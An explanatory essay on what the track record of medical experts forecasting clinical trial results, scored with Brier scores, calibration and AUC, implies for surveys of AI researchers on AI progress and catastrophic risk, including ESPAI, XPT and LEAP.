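# What the record of expert forecasts in medicine implies for surveys of experts on AI risk

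## Trial forecasts, AI risk surveys and how forecasts are scored

Expert elicitation uses a set procedure to get people who know a field to state their beliefs as numbers, usually probabilities or dates. Since the 2010s, researchers have used it on two kinds of question that are rarely considered together. Some ask doctors and medical scientists how likely a clinical trial is to succeed, wait for the trial to finish, and compare the answers with what happened. Others ask AI researchers when machines will be able to do all human work and how likely advanced AI is to end in catastrophe, and most of those answers can't be checked yet.

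Estimates of the risk from AI also circulate in politics. In September 2026, a safety researcher at Anthropic, Claude's developer, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" in the next ten years above 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026), a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg, said that a growing number of US lawmakers were calling for new rules after warnings from two Anthropic researchers. The 10% figure was one person's estimate, while surveys collect such estimates from hundreds or thousands of people. Both are hard to score because nobody can score a ten-year forecast of extinction until the ten years have passed, and nobody would be alive to score it if extinction occurred.

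Anyone deciding how much weight to give these figures can at least look at experts who made numerical forecasts about their own field and later learned how accurate they were. Medicine has such experts, and the questions they forecast often resolve within a few years.

### What a trial forecaster predicts

In a randomized trial, researchers divide patients into groups at random, give one group the new treatment and another a standard treatment or a placebo, and compare the results. Random assignment means the groups should differ systematically only in their treatment. Before the trial starts, the researchers choose a primary outcome, the main result they will use to judge the treatment, such as survival after a year or the change in a pain score. The trial is "positive" if the primary outcome favours the new treatment and the difference is statistically significant. This usually means that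 a difference at least as large would occur less than 5% of the time if the new treatment were no better than the alternative.

This makes a trial a convenient thing to forecast. The question has a yes or no answer, the team has fixed the test in advance, and the result usually ends up in public. Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022), in *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, used all three features. Between 2013 and 2017 they searched ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register of trials, every month for new entries. They then wrote to the principal investigator (the scientist who leads the trial) of 4,443 of them. The whole survey sat inside the email, took five minutes at most and paid nothing. They asked for a probability between 0% and 100% that the trial would reach significance on its primary outcome, that it would recruit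 as many patients as planned, and that it would close by the date in its register entry. (They also asked about serious side effects, but dropped those answers because trials report side effects too inconsistently.)

The researchers received replies from 740 investigators. They later looked for results in journals, on the register and in press releases, and emailed the investigators again when they found none. They coded each event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Trials that stopped early counted as 1 if the treatment was clearly working and 0 if the trial had no hope of showing a benefit. By June 2019 they had the primary outcome of 104 trials, 83 of them randomized. This was just over their target of 100, and they closed the study. Even in medicine, then, the wait for outcomes is long. Two years after the last trials were added to the register, about six in seven of the primary-outcome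 forecasts still had no known answer.

A forecast of a trial's result is easily mistaken for a forecast of whether the treatment works. Suppose a team recruits enough patients to have an 80% chance of a significant result if the treatment works as well as they hope, which is a common target. If the treatment does nothing, the trial still has about a 2.5% chance of a significant result in its favour. An investigator who is 74% sure that the treatment works as well as hoped should then give the trial a 60% chance of a positive result (0.74 × 0.8, plus 0.26 × 0.025). An investigator who is certain of it should still say only 80%. Forecasters can therefore be right about the treatment and still overrate the trial if they forget how often trials miss real effects.

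### ESPAI, XPT and LEAP

Three projects supply most of the AI figures that matter here, and they differ a good deal in how they go about it.

The oldest of these surveys is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 among people who publish at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, in which the team surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in the previous year at one of six conferences and journals. The team asks when AI will be able to do particular tasks, and when it will reach "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For questions about dates, half of the respondents give probabilities for three set years, and the other half give years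 for three set probabilities. The team then fits a smooth curve to each person's three answers. To keep the survey short, each person sees only some of the questions.

ESPAI's best-known question sets no deadline. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that AI Impacts asked respondents in 2023 how likely AI progress was to wipe out humanity or cause a similarly severe and lasting loss of human power. The median answer was 5%. Without a deadline, the question can only ever resolve as "yes", so respondents who gave low probabilities can never be credited for them.

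The Forecasting Research Institute has held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) once, in 2022. Some of the 169 participants were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or climate. The rest were superforecasters, people chosen for high accuracy in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. Participants forecast and debated in four stages over four months, with rewards both for accuracy and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts, according to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The questions ranged from AI test scores within a couple of years to human extinction by 2100, because the organisers wanted to find out whether accuracy on near questions helps show whose distant forecasts to believe. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* counts 38 resolved questions out of 172, with the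 next batch due in 2030.

In June 2025 the same institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, the AI survey that most resembles forecasting research in medicine. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. About once a month the institute sends participants five or six questions, with background figures and written rules for deciding the answers. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. They earn $2,000 for a full year of answers and can win prizes for accuracy. Because the panel stays largely the same, the institute can track changes in people's forecasts. *Experts and Superforecasters Update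 Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a question from the first survey that the institute repeated in spring 2026, which 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times.

On some LEAP questions, panelists predict the panel's own later opinion. In the first survey, the institute described three speeds of AI progress and asked panelists what share of the panel would, in 2030, pick each one as closest to reality. The average answer for "rapid" progress was 23%, which the institute at first published as a 23% chance of rapid progress. The comments under *Introducing LEAP* (2025) show that the institute corrected its text after readers objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote, for example, may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. Researchers can score the panelists' answers in 2030, but the score will measure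 how well panelists predicted one another's opinions.

### The Brier score

In an invented example, a forecaster gives each of ten trials a probability of success beforehand, and four turn out positive. Positive trials count as 1 and the others as 0. The forecaster's Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and these outcomes. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily. For a forecast of 80%, the squared difference is 0.04 if the trial succeeds and 0.64 if it fails.

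A score is hard to interpret without a baseline. Someone who says 50% every time is off by 0.5 on every trial and scores 0.25 whatever the results. Someone who says 40% every time is off by 0.6 on the four positive trials and by 0.4 on the other six, and the squared errors average 0.24. Picking numbers between 0% and 100% at random scores 0.33 on average, which is worse than always saying 50%.

Benjamin and colleagues compared the investigators' forecasts of their primary outcomes with the first two of these benchmarks, which are always saying 50% and always stating the base rate (how often an event has happened in comparable past cases). The forecasts did not beat either benchmark.

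The Brier score also has a property that matters when money is at stake. Suppose a forecaster privately believes that a trial has probability q of success, and says f. The score that forecaster should expect is

(f − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can't change the second part. The first is smallest, at zero, when f equals q. So forecasters get the best expected score by reporting exactly what they believe, without moving their forecast toward 50% to look modest or toward the extremes to look decisive. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper", and LEAP ties its accuracy prizes to proper rules for that reason.

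### Calibration, discrimination and the decomposition

Very different forecasters can get the same Brier score. For example, an optimist might give five of the ten trials an 80% chance and the other five a 40% chance. If three of the first five and one of the second five turn out positive, the optimist's Brier score is 0.24, the same as that of the person who said 40% for all ten. But the optimist knew something about which trials were more likely to succeed, because those given an 80% chance succeeded three times as often as those given 40%.

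To see where the knowledge went, sort the forecasts into groups by the probability stated. The score then splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Calibration error is the squared gap between the probability stated for a group of trials and the share of them that succeeded, averaged across groups and weighted by group size. The optimist said 80% for trials of which 60% succeeded, and 40% for trials of which 20% did. Both gaps are 0.2, so the calibration error is 0.04.

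Resolution, which is unrelated to a question "resolving", measures how much the groups' actual success rates differ. It is the squared gap between each group's success rate and the success rate of all ten trials, averaged as before. The optimist's groups succeeded 60% and 20% of the time against 40% overall, so the resolution is also 0.04. Resolution carries a minus sign because more of it is better, so for the optimist the two terms cancel.

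Uncertainty is a property of the questions, so it is the same for every forecaster who answers them. If the base rate is p, uncertainty equals p(1 − p), which here is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. It is highest, at 0.25, when half of the events happen, and approaches zero as they become very rare or very common.

Discrimination, which is closely related to resolution, is how well forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. The usual measure is the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive trial had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen non-positive one, with a tie counting as half. The ten trials form 24 pairs of one positive and one non-positive trial. The optimist ranks 12 of them correctly, ties on 10 and gets 2 the wrong way round, for an AUC of 17/24, or 0.71. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

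Here are five forecasters on the same ten trials. Uncertainty is 0.24 in every row.

| Forecasts | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.01 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Always 40% | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| The optimist: 80% on five trials, 40% on five | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| The optimist, less 20 points throughout | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 95% on the four positive trials, 70% on the other six | 0.295 | 0.24 | 0.295 | 1 |

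The person who always says 40% is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone choose between trials. The forecasts in the last row are far too hopeful and score worse than saying 50% every time, yet a funder with money for four trials could use them to pick all four winners. The fourth row shows why researchers separate the terms. A third party can subtract a constant bias if they have enough past forecasts to measure it, but they can't add resolution to forecasts that have none.

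The base rate in this example can't be known until the trials are over, so a real benchmark has to come from past cases. Benjamin and colleagues took 48.3% from earlier research on how often drugs pass from one phase of testing to the next, and 43.3% of their trials then came out positive. Forecasting 48.3% every time would have scored about 0.248 on those trials. Of that, 0.2455 would have come from uncertainty and only 0.0025 from the five-point error in the base rate.

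The uncertainty term also makes it a mistake to compare Brier scores across different sets of questions. Only 13.4% of the trials in the same study closed on time. Forecasting the historical rate of 27.3% for every trial scored 0.14, which looks far better than 0.25 but required no skill.

Very different forecasts of AI catastrophe can all score well if no catastrophe happens. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median LEAP expert put the chance that AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and at 1% if it is rapid. Suppose two people gave those figures as unconditional forecasts, a third said 10%, and 2030 passes without a catastrophe. Their Brier scores would be 0.0000006, 0.0001 and 0.01. All three are close to zero, the best possible score, even though the third forecast is more than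 a hundred times the first.

Many separate events would tell them apart, because out of a thousand such events the first person expects about one to happen and the third expects a hundred. Benjamin and colleagues had 104 forecasts of a primary outcome, each with its own outcome to check it against. The 1,321 researchers who answered ESPAI's extinction question in 2023 were all forecasting the same event. A larger sample measures AI researchers' beliefs more precisely, but there is still only one outcome to check them against.

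## How well medical experts predict trial results

Some of the researchers who surveyed principal investigators had already published a similar test of cancer specialists. In *Can Oncologists Predict the Efficacy of Treatments in Randomized Trials?*, Benjamin, Mandel and colleagues (2021) recruited 137 oncologists from several countries who specialized in genitourinary, lung or colorectal cancer. Each predicted the primary outcomes of five active randomized trials in their own subspecialty, none of which had announced results.

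The oncologists were about right on the overall rate of positive results. Their average forecast was 34%, and 40% of the trials were positive. But they were barely better than chance at predicting which trials would be positive, with an AUC of 0.52. Their mean Brier score (lower is better) was 0.29, which is better than picking numbers at random (0.33) but worse than saying 50% every time (0.25).

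It may seem odd that people who had the level about right could lose to someone who says 50% to everything. The reason is the spread of their forecasts. For any set of forecasts,

Brier score = (mean forecast − base rate)² + variance of the forecasts + base rate × (1 − base rate) − 2 × covariance of forecasts and outcomes

The first term is 0.06², or 0.0036, and the third is 0.24. With an AUC so close to 0.5, the covariance is probably close to zero. That leaves about 0.046 for the variance of the forecasts, or a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points. An oncologist who forecast 34% for every trial would have scored 0.244. The oncologists instead went above 34% for some trials and below it for others, which made their scores worse because the adjustments had almost nothing to do with the results. Jonathan Kimmelman, the study's senior author, said in The ASCO Post's *Ethical Considerations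 Before Launching a Clinical Cancer Trial* that the experts would have done better to abstain.

The best score in the study, 0.19, came from an algorithm "trained on base rates". The study's abstract does not explain how the algorithm worked. If all trials count equally and 40% are positive, giving every trial the same forecast scores 0.24 at best. The 48.3% that the team later used as a base rate for the investigators' trials would have scored 0.247. So the algorithm probably gave different trials different forecasts, perhaps by type of cancer. For example, it would score about 0.19 if it forecast 62% for half of the trials and 18% for the other half, and those shares of each half were positive.

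Uneven weighting is another possibility. If more oncologists forecast the trials that failed, so that only a quarter of all forecasts concerned positive trials, predicting a 25% chance of a positive result every time would also score 0.19. And if the algorithm took its rates from the same trials it forecast, nobody could have known those rates beforehand. Until the method is clear, 0.25 is the safer benchmark.

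### Scores from other trial-forecasting studies

In the same interview, Kimmelman said that the result needed replication and that better incentives for accuracy might have changed it. He also mentioned an unpublished study in which oncologists had shown "surprisingly high skill". This was probably the study that Doussau, Kane and colleagues later published as *The impact of feedback training on prediction of cancer clinical trial results* (2023). They collected 1,217 forecasts of 25 trials from 148 specialists in breast cancer, leukemia and lymphoma. Some of the specialists first had a short training session, which made no measurable difference. The groups with and without training both scored better than 0.25, and their forecasts were well calibrated.

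The table also includes the principal investigators and a study of neurologists by Atanasov, Diamantaras and colleagues (2020), *Wisdom of the expert crowd prediction of response*. The neurologists' scores are averages of the group's forecasts on a different version of the Brier scale, so they can only be interpreted by comparison with the noncommittal forecast for the same trial.

| Study and forecasters | Trials | Brier score | Noncommittal forecast | AUC |
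|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamin and colleagues: 137 oncologists | 15 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Benjamin and colleagues: 104 principal investigators | 104 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Doussau and colleagues: 148 cancer specialists | 25 | 0.21 (trained), 0.22 (untrained) | 0.25 | 0.73 (trained), 0.70 (untrained) |
| Atanasov and colleagues: 71 neurologists, stroke | 1 | 0.340 | 0.185 | – |
| The same, multiple sclerosis | 1 | 0.107 | 0.098 | – |
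| The same, amyotrophic lateral sclerosis | 1 | 0.090 | 0.090 | – |

(The figure of 15 trials assumes five separate trials for each of the three subspecialties.)

The investigators ranked trials better than anyone else in the table, but they were too optimistic, which cancelled out that advantage in their Brier score. Their trials may also have been easier to rank. The 104 trials tested drugs, supplements, devices and behavioural treatments; 64 were early-phase, and only 12 were about cancer. Putting trials in roughly the right order takes less skill when their chances of success are very different. Fifteen trials of treatments for three kinds of cancer are likely to be more alike.

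The two cancer studies are harder to reconcile. The specialists treated different cancers and forecast different trials, some of which may have had better evidence behind them. Incentives may have differed too. The difference in results could also be due to chance, since the samples were small, at 15 and 25 trials.

### Hundreds of forecasts, fifteen outcomes

If all 137 oncologists answered all five questions, they made 685 forecasts, or about 46 per trial. All the forecasts for a trial are scored against the same result, so if the trial had had the opposite result, every one of those scores would have changed.

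A forecast of f has a squared error of (1 − f)² if the trial is positive and f² if it isn't, a difference of 1 − 2f. At the oncologists' average forecast of 34%, that difference is 0.32, so one such reversal among fifteen trials changes the mean Brier score by about 0.02. If two of the six positive trials had failed, the same forecasts would have scored about 0.25 instead of 0.29, matching someone who always says 50%.

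The AUC is even less stable. If someone with no skill ranked fifteen trials, six of them positive, their AUC would fall between about 0.2 and 0.8 in 95 out of 100 such sets. Averaging over many oncologists removes much of their individual noise, but it can't remove the luck of which fifteen trials were drawn.

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for answers that share a cause. If n forecasts come in groups of m about the same trial, and the errors within a group have a correlation of ρ, then the forecasts are worth only

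n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, chosen only for illustration, the 685 forecasts would be worth about 48. Recruiting twice as many oncologists would raise that to 49, and no number of oncologists could raise it above 50. Adding ten trials, with 46 forecasts each, would raise it to about 79.

The published 95% confidence interval is 0.28 to 0.33 for the oncologists' score and 0.20 to 0.30 for the investigators' score. The investigators' interval is twice as wide, even though their score covers 104 different trials. The oncologists' interval is probably narrower because it measures how much the score would change if other oncologists forecast the same trials. Anyone using expert forecasts needs to know how much the score would change with other trials. When the researchers averaged the oncologists' forecasts into one per trial, the interval ran from 0.16 to 0.36,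 which includes both excellent forecasting and forecasting worse than random numbers.

The more encouraging result from Doussau and colleagues needs the same caution. Their intervals are also narrow (0.20 to 0.24 for the untrained group), but they too had only 25 outcomes.

### Trials start where the answer is in doubt

Even an excellent forecaster might struggle to rank clinical trials, because researchers are only supposed to run them when the answer is uncertain. This condition is usually called equipoise, which *Evidence-based uncertainty* defines as rational uncertainty, within the expert community as a whole, about which treatment is better. If doctors already know that a drug works, giving half of the patients something else is hard to justify, and if they know that it doesn't work, there is no reason to test it.

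Patients' willingness to take part further limits which trials can be run. According to *When is it rational to participate in a clinical trial?*, fewer than 3% of patients would accept random assignment if one treatment had more than an 80% chance of being better.

The record of past trials fits this account. In *Medical research* (2013), Djulbegovic, Kumar and colleagues reported that new treatments had done better than standard ones just over half the time across decades of trials. The forecast for a positive trial should be lower than 50%, because a treatment can do slightly better without the difference being statistically significant. *Treatment success in pragmatic randomised controlled trials* cites a review of US National Cancer Institute trials from 1955 to 2000. In that review, 24% of the results significantly favoured the new treatment, although the researchers preferred it in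 41% of comparisons.

It is possible to work out how much equipoise limits a forecaster. Suppose each trial has a true chance of success, meaning the best probability that anyone could give from the evidence available when it starts, and suppose a perfect forecaster always states that number. Let m be the average chance across trials, and D the average gap between the chances of two trials picked at random. The perfect forecaster's AUC is then

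0.5 + D / (4m(1 − m))

If the true chances are spread evenly between 20% and 80%, m is 0.5 and D is 0.2 (a third of the range), so a perfect forecaster would have an AUC of 0.70 and an expected Brier score of 0.22. If the chances run only from 40% to 60%, the AUC drops to 0.57 and the expected Brier score rises to 0.247, hardly better than the scores of someone with no knowledge.

The specialists in breast and blood cancers achieved almost exactly the first pair of numbers. The match is partly luck, because nobody knows how widely the true chances are spread, and the patients' 80% limit is about which treatment is better, while a trial also has to reach statistical significance. Still, an AUC of about 0.7 may be close to the best that anyone can do on trials like these.

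Equipoise can't explain the oncologists' score of 0.29, though. If every trial is a close call, forecasters should keep all their forecasts near the base rate, which would have scored about 0.24. Equipoise also doesn't easily explain why one group of cancer specialists had an AUC of 0.52 and another 0.70, since both forecast randomized trials that should have met the same ethical condition.

The ethical standard for enrolling patients in trials may help explain why individual oncologists spread their forecasts so widely. As Kimmelman told The ASCO Post, the older standard was individual equipoise, under which a doctor who came to prefer one treatment had to stop enrolling patients. The Canadian bioethicist Benjamin Freedman proposed a looser standard, clinical equipoise, which only requires uncertainty in the expert community. Individual doctors can have strong opinions as long as their competent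 colleagues disagree. If half of the experts give a trial a 90% chance and the other half give it 10%, the community is undecided, but the experts' Brier scores will average 0.41 whatever happens. The average of their forecasts, 50%, will score 0.25, which is better because lower scores mean smaller errors.

### What statistical models can predict

An AUC near 0.5 can mean that the trials were unpredictable or that the forecasters missed useful information. A model that uses only information available beforehand can help tell these apart, because if it ranks the trials well, they were at least partly predictable.

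Czech, Wojdyla and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical Advancement Forecasting*, built such a model for drug development. For each pair of a disease and a drug target (the molecule in the body that a drug acts on), it predicted whether any drug would move past phase 2, the stage of mid-sized trials that look for early signs of benefit. The researchers fitted the model to pairs that first reached phase 2 between 1990 and 2015 and tested it on 9,010 pairs that did so between 2016 and 2022, of which 812 (9%) had moved past phase 2. With some exceptions, mainly genetic evidence, the model used only information published before the year of a pair's first phase 2 trial.

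The model's AUC was 0.60. A more flexible model that could capture interactions between the inputs did worse, at 0.54. Adding the number of years since a pair entered phase 2 raised the AUC to 0.72, but much of that gain probably arose because a pair that entered in 2016 has had more time to advance than one that entered in 2022. A forecaster at the start of phase 2 couldn't use that information.

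Some of the model's predictions were better than its average suggests. In each area of medicine, the ten pairs that the model ranked highest were on average 5.8 times as likely to advance as the rest. For the top hundred, the ratio was only 1.8. The model had little information about most pairs, because about 77% of them had no direct evidence linking the target to the disease. Where such evidence existed, it could be quite informative. A panel of experts might likewise know about a few questions and guess at the others, and a single AUC would not show this.

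However, moving past phase 2 is different from having a positive trial. A company can drop a promising drug for lack of money, or continue developing one after a disappointing result.

### AI forecasts on CT Open

*CT Open* (Wang, Zheng et al., 2026) describes a public competition that is closer to the oncologists' task. Four times a year, anyone can submit predictions about randomized drug trials using any method. Submissions close before a three-month window opens, and the organisers score only trials whose first public results appear in that window.

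Most of the organisers' work goes into showing that nobody could have looked up the answer. Trial results often appear in conference abstracts, press releases or company accounts long before they reach the official register, so the organisers use AI-run web searches to find and exclude such trials. To test the method, they hand-checked 50 trials that had passed, spending up to four hours on each. They found a possible leak in one, a blurry photograph on LinkedIn of a conference poster.

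The organisers scheduled the first live round for summer 2026. Their paper reports scores on two earlier sets, one of 314 trials with no public results before the end of January 2025 and one of 240 trials with none before the end of August 2025. Most questions ask whether the treatment will be significantly better than its comparator on a named outcome. The measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of "yes" and "no" cases that a system gets right, so guessing scores 50%. For plain yes-or-no answers, balanced accuracy equals the AUC, which allows a rough comparison with the doctors.

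OpenAI's GPT-5, given only a description of the trial, scored 71% on these questions in the first set and 74% in the second. A random forest, a standard statistical method, scored 64% and 62%. The team fitted it to register data such as trial phase and size. The language models in the paper all date from 2025 or earlier, so current systems may well do better.

On other kinds of question, scores changed a lot between the two sets. When predicting whether a trial would meet a particular endpoint, GPT-5 scored 78% in the first set and 58% in the second, where a simple neural network scored 68%. On three-way questions (better, worse or no different), the random forest fell from 79% to 46%. Each set has only about fifty of these, so the small-sample problem applies to the models' scores as well.

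Claude Opus 4.5's scores show why the strict dates matter. Its training data ran to August 2025, after trial results in the first set had begun to appear. In that set, it beat both other commercial models on four of the six measures. In the second set, whose trial results came out after its training data ended, it led on none and came last on four. Wang and colleagues suspect that it had learned some of the earlier answers in training.

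They also tried giving the models about fifteen similar completed trials with their results. This usually helped a little on the main type of question. GPT-5, for example, gained less than a point in either set. In early tests, adding results from animal and observational studies consistently made the forecasts worse. Similar trials can also mislead. One smaller model, asked about a trial called MIRACLE, found a comparable trial called MARVEL but didn't account for the fact that MIRACLE was enrolling the patients MARVEL had excluded.

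The 137 oncologists probably left information unused. A base-rate algorithm did better on the same trials, scoring 0.19 against their 0.29, although its unknown method and the small number of trials weaken the comparison. There is little sign that the other groups left information unused. GPT-5 scored 0.71 and 0.74, about the same as the breast and blood cancer specialists (0.70 and 0.73) and slightly below the investigators (0.76). These groups forecast different trials, so small differences mean nothing, but we would expect similar scores if equipoise sets a limit somewhere above 0.7. Newer AI systems may show that the limit is higher.

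### Planning a survey around uncertain skill

Someone designing a survey of AI experts could start by assuming that specialists will have Brier scores between 0.21 and 0.29 on hard yes-or-no questions about their own field. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25, so specialists in this range may do better or worse than that, and you can't tell which from their job titles. It therefore makes sense to set a simple benchmark for every question before collecting answers. This will be difficult for many AI questions because there is no record of comparable cases from which to take a base rate.

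The range applies to questions whose answers are in doubt. Survey designers tend to choose such questions, much as researchers choose trials, because there is little point in asking something every expert would answer the same way. Including a few easier questions would help show whether a weak score arose because the experts forecast poorly or because the questions chosen were hard.

Experts' forecasts can also differ widely without predicting the outcome. The oncologists' forecasts had a standard deviation of about 21 points and almost no relation to the results. Similarly, if one AI researcher gives a 5% chance of some event and another gives 40%, both may be reacting to things that don't predict whether it will happen. A survey designer can test this only by including questions whose answers will become known.

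Showing that a panel forecasts better than someone who always says 50% takes many questions. Suppose the panel is as good as the perfect forecaster in the earlier example, with an expected score of 0.22. Its average advantage is 0.03, but the advantage on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.16. The designer would need about 210 independent questions for an 80% chance of detecting the advantage. With 25 questions, the standard error is about as large as the advantage. XPT had 38 resolved questions at the institute's last count, and they probably count as fewer than 38 independent ones, since one period of rapid AI progress can resolve several at once.

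## How AI forecasters have done, and how far the two cases are alike

The 38 XPT questions that had resolved by mid-2025 covered AI, clean energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. Participants answered them in 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and most of them expected much less from AI than it went on to do. The Forecasting Research Institute worked out how much probability each group had given to four AI results that occurred:

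| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These figures look worse than they are. They are probably the chances forecasters gave of AI doing at least as well as it did. If so, even an excellent forecaster would not have given close to 100%, because the threshold is the actual result. A well-calibrated forecaster's figure is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 100%, so the average should be compared with 50%.

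Four questions are also a small sample. If they were independent, a calibrated forecaster would give the actual outcomes an average probability as low as the superforecasters' 9.7% about once in 1,000 tries, and as low as the domain experts' 24.6% about once in 25. But the same advances in language models contributed to all four results. If the results always moved together, they would count as one question, and the chances would be about one in 10 and one in four. The real chances are somewhere in between, so the superforecasters were probably too cautious, while the domain experts may just have been unlucky.

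Both groups made the opposite mistake on climate technology, expecting faster progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median domain expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median domain expert 0.60 million.

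The domain experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did on both AI and climate, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, while a comparison sample of the educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

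### Forecasts that AI overtook early

LEAP's panelists made their forecasts three years later, after seeing much more progress, but their forecasts were still too low on several measures. One is FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a mathematics PhD student several days. In summer 2025, according to Murphy and colleagues, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 75% of them by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts gave a central forecast of 90% or more. The best score had reached 94% by September 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd, a writer on AI who is on the LEAP panel, had forecast 32% for the end of 2026.

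AI overtook a forecast about programming even faster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a survey that closed on December 20, 2025. The median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33%. A reader commented on the article that the test set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers. Before that, the four leading models had each solved one. The forecast was clearly too low, but two lucky solutions could move the score by 13 points.

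The third measure comes from METR, an organisation that tests the length of software tasks AI can complete, measured by how long a human expert would take. In spring 2026, the longest tasks that AI completed with 80% reliability took people about an hour and a half. The median LEAP expert expected that time to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model three days before the survey closed.

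In the same survey, the median expert gave even odds that AI would reach eight hours by 2030. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in about eight months means doubling roughly every seven months, while going from 3.4 to eight hours over the following three or four years means doubling only every two and a half to three years. The two medians may not come from the same people, but together they suggest that the panel expected a fast trend to slow very soon. Todd admits to something similar. Progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd's early forecasts were often halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one.

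Forecasts that were too cautious can be proved wrong sooner than forecasts that were too bold, so any early list of failures will contain many of them. If someone forecasts that a score will reach 75% by 2030, a fast rise can show in 2026 that the forecast was too low, but nobody can show that it was too high until 2030. The Olympiad question in XPT has the same problem, since a gold medal could settle it at any time.

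A survey with one fixed closing date avoids this. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored 421 people's forecasts of where AI would stand at the end of 2025. The median forecast was almost exactly right for FrontierMath (40%, against a result of 40.7%) and for RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research (1.1 against 1.13). It was too low for computer use (60% against 72.6%) and for a cybersecurity test (62% against 82%), and somewhat too high for a set of programming tasks (88% against 80.9%).

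This is the best result in the AI record, but the forecasters were an unusual group. Most had found the survey through the social media posts and newsletter of a publication called AI Digest, and half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Their overall median forecast for FrontierMath was right partly because many of them answered after OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its o3 model had scored 24%, up from a previous best of 2%. Among people who answered before the announcement, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was already too low by the end of 2024, according to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*.

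Some forecasts of AI's effects outside the laboratory were too low and others were too high. The same 421 people expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Todd notes that most forecasters rightly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by late 2026.

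### The forecast of a solved Millennium Prize Problem

The largest known forecasting error comes from ESPAI, a survey that AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. It covered more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. According to Todd, their median estimate was that AI would first solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose those seven problems in 2000 as the most important in mathematics, and mathematicians had solved only one of them by 2025.

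On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium problems. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that he found it with the company's model Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Todd reports that AI also seems to have solved another Millennium problem in September, on the equations of fluid flow, though formally validating that result could take several years.

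The solution came 28 years before the median forecast, but a median date only marks when the chance reaches 50%. A researcher who expected a 50% chance of a solution within 30 years, with the same chance in each year the problem remained unsolved, should have given about a 4.5% chance of a solution within the first two years. So the result was a serious surprise, but the researchers' answers hadn't ruled it out.

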